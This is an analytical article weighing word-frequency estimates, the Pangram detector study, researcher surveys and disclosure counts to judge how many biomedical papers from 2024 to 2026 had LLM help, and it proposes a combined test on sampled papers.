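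Converting word frequencies into a share of papers depends heavily on how people use LLMs. Lee calculated that the vocabulary of Korean abstracts in 2026 would fit an LLM share of 77% to 97% if LLMs had drafted the abstracts from scratch, but that light polishing could not have produced it even if every abstract had been polished.

Topaz and Bahl are right that word counts alone don't give a calibrated percentage. This objection matters less for a lower bound, which doesn't require knowing how many marker words an LLM adds. But the bound still depends on the forecast of how often markers would appear in unaided writing, and on how common LLM use is among authors who would have used markers anyway.

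The objection is strongest for comparisons between groups, because some groups may delete more of the words chatbots overuse than other groups do. These comparisons include the preprint's ranking of countries and Siler's finding that LLM use is related to authors' institutions and regions.

### A detector that flags one paper in eight

Text detectors don't need a forecast of normal word use, so they could provide an independent check. The older detector studies are not much help, because they cover papers from 2023 or earlier and their tools were unreliable. The preprint's overview includes an estimate that 10% of abstracts from December 2022 to February 2023 were LLM-written. Authors must have finished most of those before ChatGPT came out, so the detectors were probably mostly wrong. In another study, two detectors flagged 7% and 4% of the same set of abstracts on language processing. Holzwarth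 and colleagues left out that study's third detector because it flagged many papers from before 2022.

Richard She's study, which the overview does not include, is better. It used Pangram, a neural network trained to recognize AI-written text even after someone has paraphrased it to avoid detection. Pangram divides a paper into overlapping passages of several hundred words and scores how likely each is to be AI-written. The study covered papers from 13 biomedical journals in full except for their methods sections. Pangram classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of the 2025 papers. In most of these, it flagged text in just a few places. Only six of 5,077 papers appeared to be entirely AI-generated.

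False alarms can't explain this result. Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021, so its false-alarm rate is very likely below 0.3%. No passage in those papers scored above 50%.

She also tested whether Pangram misses AI text. LLMs wrote a new abstract, introduction or discussion for ten papers from 2021, using the rest of each paper as a guide. Pangram recognized all the sections written by three leading models. It did slightly worse with GPT-5.1, which had only just come out, fully flagging 7 of 10 abstracts, 8 of 10 introductions and 9 of 10 discussions. So Pangram is good at recognizing sections that an LLM wrote from scratch, but she did not test it on human text that an LLM had polished, which is the case that matters most for a comparison with the 77%.

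Some of the distance between 12.4% and 77% comes from the choice of texts:

- **Methods sections.** Leaving them out can explain at most 9 points, because the preprint estimates that 68% of papers from 2025 had LLM help in the Discussion alone.
- **Journals.** She's 13 journals include *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, which had very few flagged papers and, in 2024 abstracts, only about half of PubMed's average frequency gap. If LLM use in all 13 journals were half the preprint's average, about 38% of their papers would still be assisted.
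- **Countries.** The detector's figures are much lower within single countries too, for example 32% for South Korea, compared with the preprint's 85%.

The rest of the gap would have to come from the difference between generating text and editing it. Pangram flagged about one in six of the assisted papers in She's journals if 77% of the papers there were assisted, or about one in three if 38% were. In the other assisted papers, LLMs would have edited the text too lightly for Pangram to flag it, or authors would have rewritten what the LLMs produced.

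Surveys suggest this is plausible. In one from spring 2024, 28% of 5,229 researchers had used an LLM to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft, a ratio of about ten to three. In another, 50% had used one to fix grammar or rephrase text and 21% to draft paragraphs from ideas. Some researchers who drafted with an LLM would have revised the text heavily before publication, which would reduce the number of papers with a detectable passage.

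She found further evidence in the detector's scores. Papers from 2025 had more passages with intermediate scores, which were higher than in earlier years but too low for Pangram to flag. She thinks authors generated this text with an AI and then rewrote it over several rounds. Human text polished by an LLM could produce the same scores, however. The scores therefore support the idea that much LLM use goes unflagged, but they don't show what kind of use it is.

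The earlier years are harder to reconcile. If the preprint is right that 52% of 2024 papers were assisted, and Pangram caught a constant one in six of them, it would have flagged about 8% of that year's papers. But she found hardly any from 2022 to 2024. Perhaps authors moved from using LLMs for light editing to drafting whole passages with them around the time they wrote the 2025 papers. Pangram may also be less sensitive to text from 2023 models, or the preprint's estimate for 2024 may be too high. We can't tell which of these is true from the published figures.

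Gray says in 王's story that detection tools give similar results for polished and fully generated papers. This is certainly true of word counts. If it were also true of Pangram, the detector would flag polished papers as often as generated ones, and the distinction could not explain the low figure. The intermediate scores suggest that Pangram does respond to the amount of AI text, but this needs a direct test. One option is to have LLMs polish a few hundred papers from 2021 to different degrees, then run both Pangram and the marker count on the results.

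Such a test would also have to examine what the LLM changed. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026), LLMs revised human-written essays from 2021. Even when asked to make only grammar edits, they significantly altered the meaning. An author who sincerely reports using a chatbot only for proofreading may therefore have published a fair amount of its wording. This makes it more believable that "light" editing adds marker words to a paper, but it also blurs the line between edited and generated text.

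### What researchers say in surveys

Holzwarth and colleagues collected surveys that asked about uses likely to affect the text of a paper. These are some of the results:

| Date | Respondents | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2023 | 3,838 postdocs | Refining text | 20% |
| July–August 2023 | 2,165 authors in PubMed | Writing or editing manuscripts | 22% |
| November 2023–April 2024 | 816 researchers in Semantic Scholar | Fixing grammar or rephrasing | 50% |
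| January–March 2024 | 2,021 researchers in Scopus | Proofreading drafts | 17% |
| March–April 2024 | 1,043 researchers | Proofreading and editing | 38% |
| March–May 2024 | 5,229 researchers | Editing their own paper | 28% |
| April–June 2024 | 226 medical researchers | Revision and editing | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | 341–557 people in academia, healthcare and other fields | Writing assistance, including copyediting and translation | 71% |

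The last row shows a survey by the publisher Wiley. The preprint reports the survey's result as over 70% and describes it as agreeing well with the word-based estimates. 王 gives the figure as 71%.

The surveys from late 2023 to mid-2024 asked about similar activities, but their results range from 8% to 50%, so question wording and the choice of respondents matter a great deal. Such a wide range also makes it easy to find a survey that agrees with a given estimate. The preprint's estimate for full papers from 2024 is 52%, higher than any of these results, even though authors wrote many of those papers before the surveys took place. The preprint agrees well mainly with Wiley's 2025 survey.

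Wiley's figure comes from 341 to 557 respondents, so its sampling error is only four or five percentage points either way. The mix of respondents is a bigger concern, because people interested in AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it, and some respondents from healthcare or industry may rarely write papers. *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, a Japanese series on how AI may change the lives of biologists, mentions a publisher's survey of about 5,000 researchers, released in February 2025, in which life scientists were the most cautious about AI, so a survey across all fields could overstate LLM use in biomedicine.

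Under-reporting, by contrast, would make the survey figure too low. Holzwarth and colleagues suspect that people use LLMs more often than they admit, and point out that survey questions cover specific uses and can miss others. If a quarter of the 29% who did not report using LLMs for writing had in fact done so, the true figure would be 78%.

A survey also counts people, while the preprint counts papers. Someone who has used a chatbot for writing may not use it for every paper, which makes the share of papers lower than the share of people. But most biomedical papers have several authors, and help from an LLM to any one of them makes the paper LLM-assisted, which makes the share of papers higher. The following calculation starts from Wiley's 71% and assumes that co-authors decide independently:

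| Authors who work on the text | LLM users apply it to | Share of papers that are LLM-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| One | Half of their papers | 36% |
| Two | Half of their papers | 58% |
| Three | Half of their papers | 73% |
| One | All of their papers | 71% |
| Two | All of their papers | 92% |

Co-authors often have similar habits, so adding authors has a smaller effect than this. Still, the same survey result is compatible with an LLM share of 36% or 92%, and the survey doesn't provide the information needed to choose between them.

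A larger survey from 2026 is more useful because it asked how often people use AI. According to *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, the white paper *AI for Science 2026* collected answers from 10,480 researchers in 117 countries and regions in March 2026. Of these, 44.6% said they use AI every time or almost every time they polish or edit a paper. The share was 46.8% among researchers with less than three years' experience and 36.1% among those with 20 years or more, mainly because more of the experienced group did not use AI at all.

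If a single person edited each paper, these habitual users alone would have edited about 45% of papers, and occasional users would add to that. With two independent editors per paper, at least one would be a habitual user in 69% of papers, and with three, in 83%. An LLM share of 89% is therefore possible even if few respondents lied. However, these answers describe writing habits in March 2026, when LLM use was probably more common than when authors wrote the papers published in December 2025.

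The same series cites a June 2024 survey at two large German research organizations, with more than 6,000 responses, in which 22.2% of respondents did not use AI at all. If everyone wrote alone, at most 78% of papers could have had LLM help. But a paper by one user and one non-user can still be LLM-assisted, so the survey doesn't rule out a higher share.

### How many papers disclose it

Disclosures are made in individual papers, so counting them doesn't require converting a share of people into a share of papers, but very few papers include them. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) describes an analysis by Yi Bu of Peking University and colleagues. They searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76, or about 0.1%, that disclosed the use of AI writing tools. About 70% of journals had AI policies,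 most of which required disclosure. They found no significant difference in AI use between journals with and without such policies.

If half of the 75,000 papers had LLM help, only about one in 500 assisted papers disclosed it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) gives a much higher rate for the same study, one in 40 of the papers suspected of using AI. If both figures refer to the same collection, the researchers suspected only about 3,000 papers, or 4%. The disclosure rate among LLM users therefore depends heavily on the estimate of how many papers used LLMs.

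Stigma is one possible reason authors don't disclose LLM use, according to Times Higher Education. Another is that many policies exempt copyediting, so many authors aren't required to declare anything. That exemption doesn't cover the six papers that Pangram classified as entirely AI-generated. A manual check found no disclosure in any of them, although the journals required it. In telescoper's experience, authors who do declare LLM use also understate how much they used it.

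Disclosure is much more common in biology preprints. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, Abrishami found that 17% of these preprints acknowledge using an LLM, nearly as many as acknowledge specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. An acknowledgment of LLM use can also refer to programming or data analysis, so the 17% is not strictly a minimum for LLM-assisted writing.

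Disclosure rates can also change too quickly to be a good guide to AI use. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. In 6%, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. AI use may have grown that fast, but authors may also have become more willing to mention it, perhaps because a contribution to a proof is less embarrassing to admit than help with prose.

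### What agreement between the sources would prove

The word-based studies share a weakness. Siler, Gray, Kousha and Thelwall, and Holzwarth and colleagues all compare recent papers with writing from before ChatGPT, as do Saad and Ting, who estimate 54% for astronomy papers from 2025. If people had begun to use more marker words without LLMs, all these estimates would be too high. Close agreement between them would suggest that the different ways of converting word counts into a share of papers work similarly well, but it would not show that the forecast of how people would write without LLMs is right.

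Surveys and detectors don't depend on that forecast, so they are better evidence that LLMs caused most of the change in vocabulary. In surveys, reported use of LLMs for writing rose from about 20% in 2023 to 71% in mid-2025, while the preprint's estimates rose from 19% to 77%. The detector Pangram also flagged far more papers in 2025 than before. All three probably wouldn't have risen so sharply if authors were just imitating a fashionable style.

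The match between 71% and 77% is much weaker evidence for the exact level. The survey result could correspond to anything from about a third to nine tenths of papers, so it would have seemed to match an estimate of 50% or 90% too. The figures also cover different periods. People surveyed in mid-2025 were describing papers that would mostly appear in late 2025 or 2026, so December's 89% may be the fairer comparison.

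Pangram's 12.4% does not refute the 77% unless Pangram can recognize light editing. If it cannot, a Pangram result close to 77% would not have confirmed the preprint's estimate of the share of papers with *any* LLM help either. It would have suggested that most papers contain long AI-written passages, and the share with some help would then probably be even higher.

A stronger test would compare surveys, marker words and detectors on the same papers. Researchers could draw a random sample from December 2025, ask the authors in confidence which parts an LLM had written or edited, and compare their answers with the papers' marker words and detector scores. Some authors would not reply or would not tell the truth, but the results would show how often lightly edited papers lack markers and how many of them a detector misses. They would also begin to provide the calibration that Topaz and Bahl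 found missing. Siler suggests in 王's story that future research should look more closely at how people use LLMs, and the same survey could ask about that.
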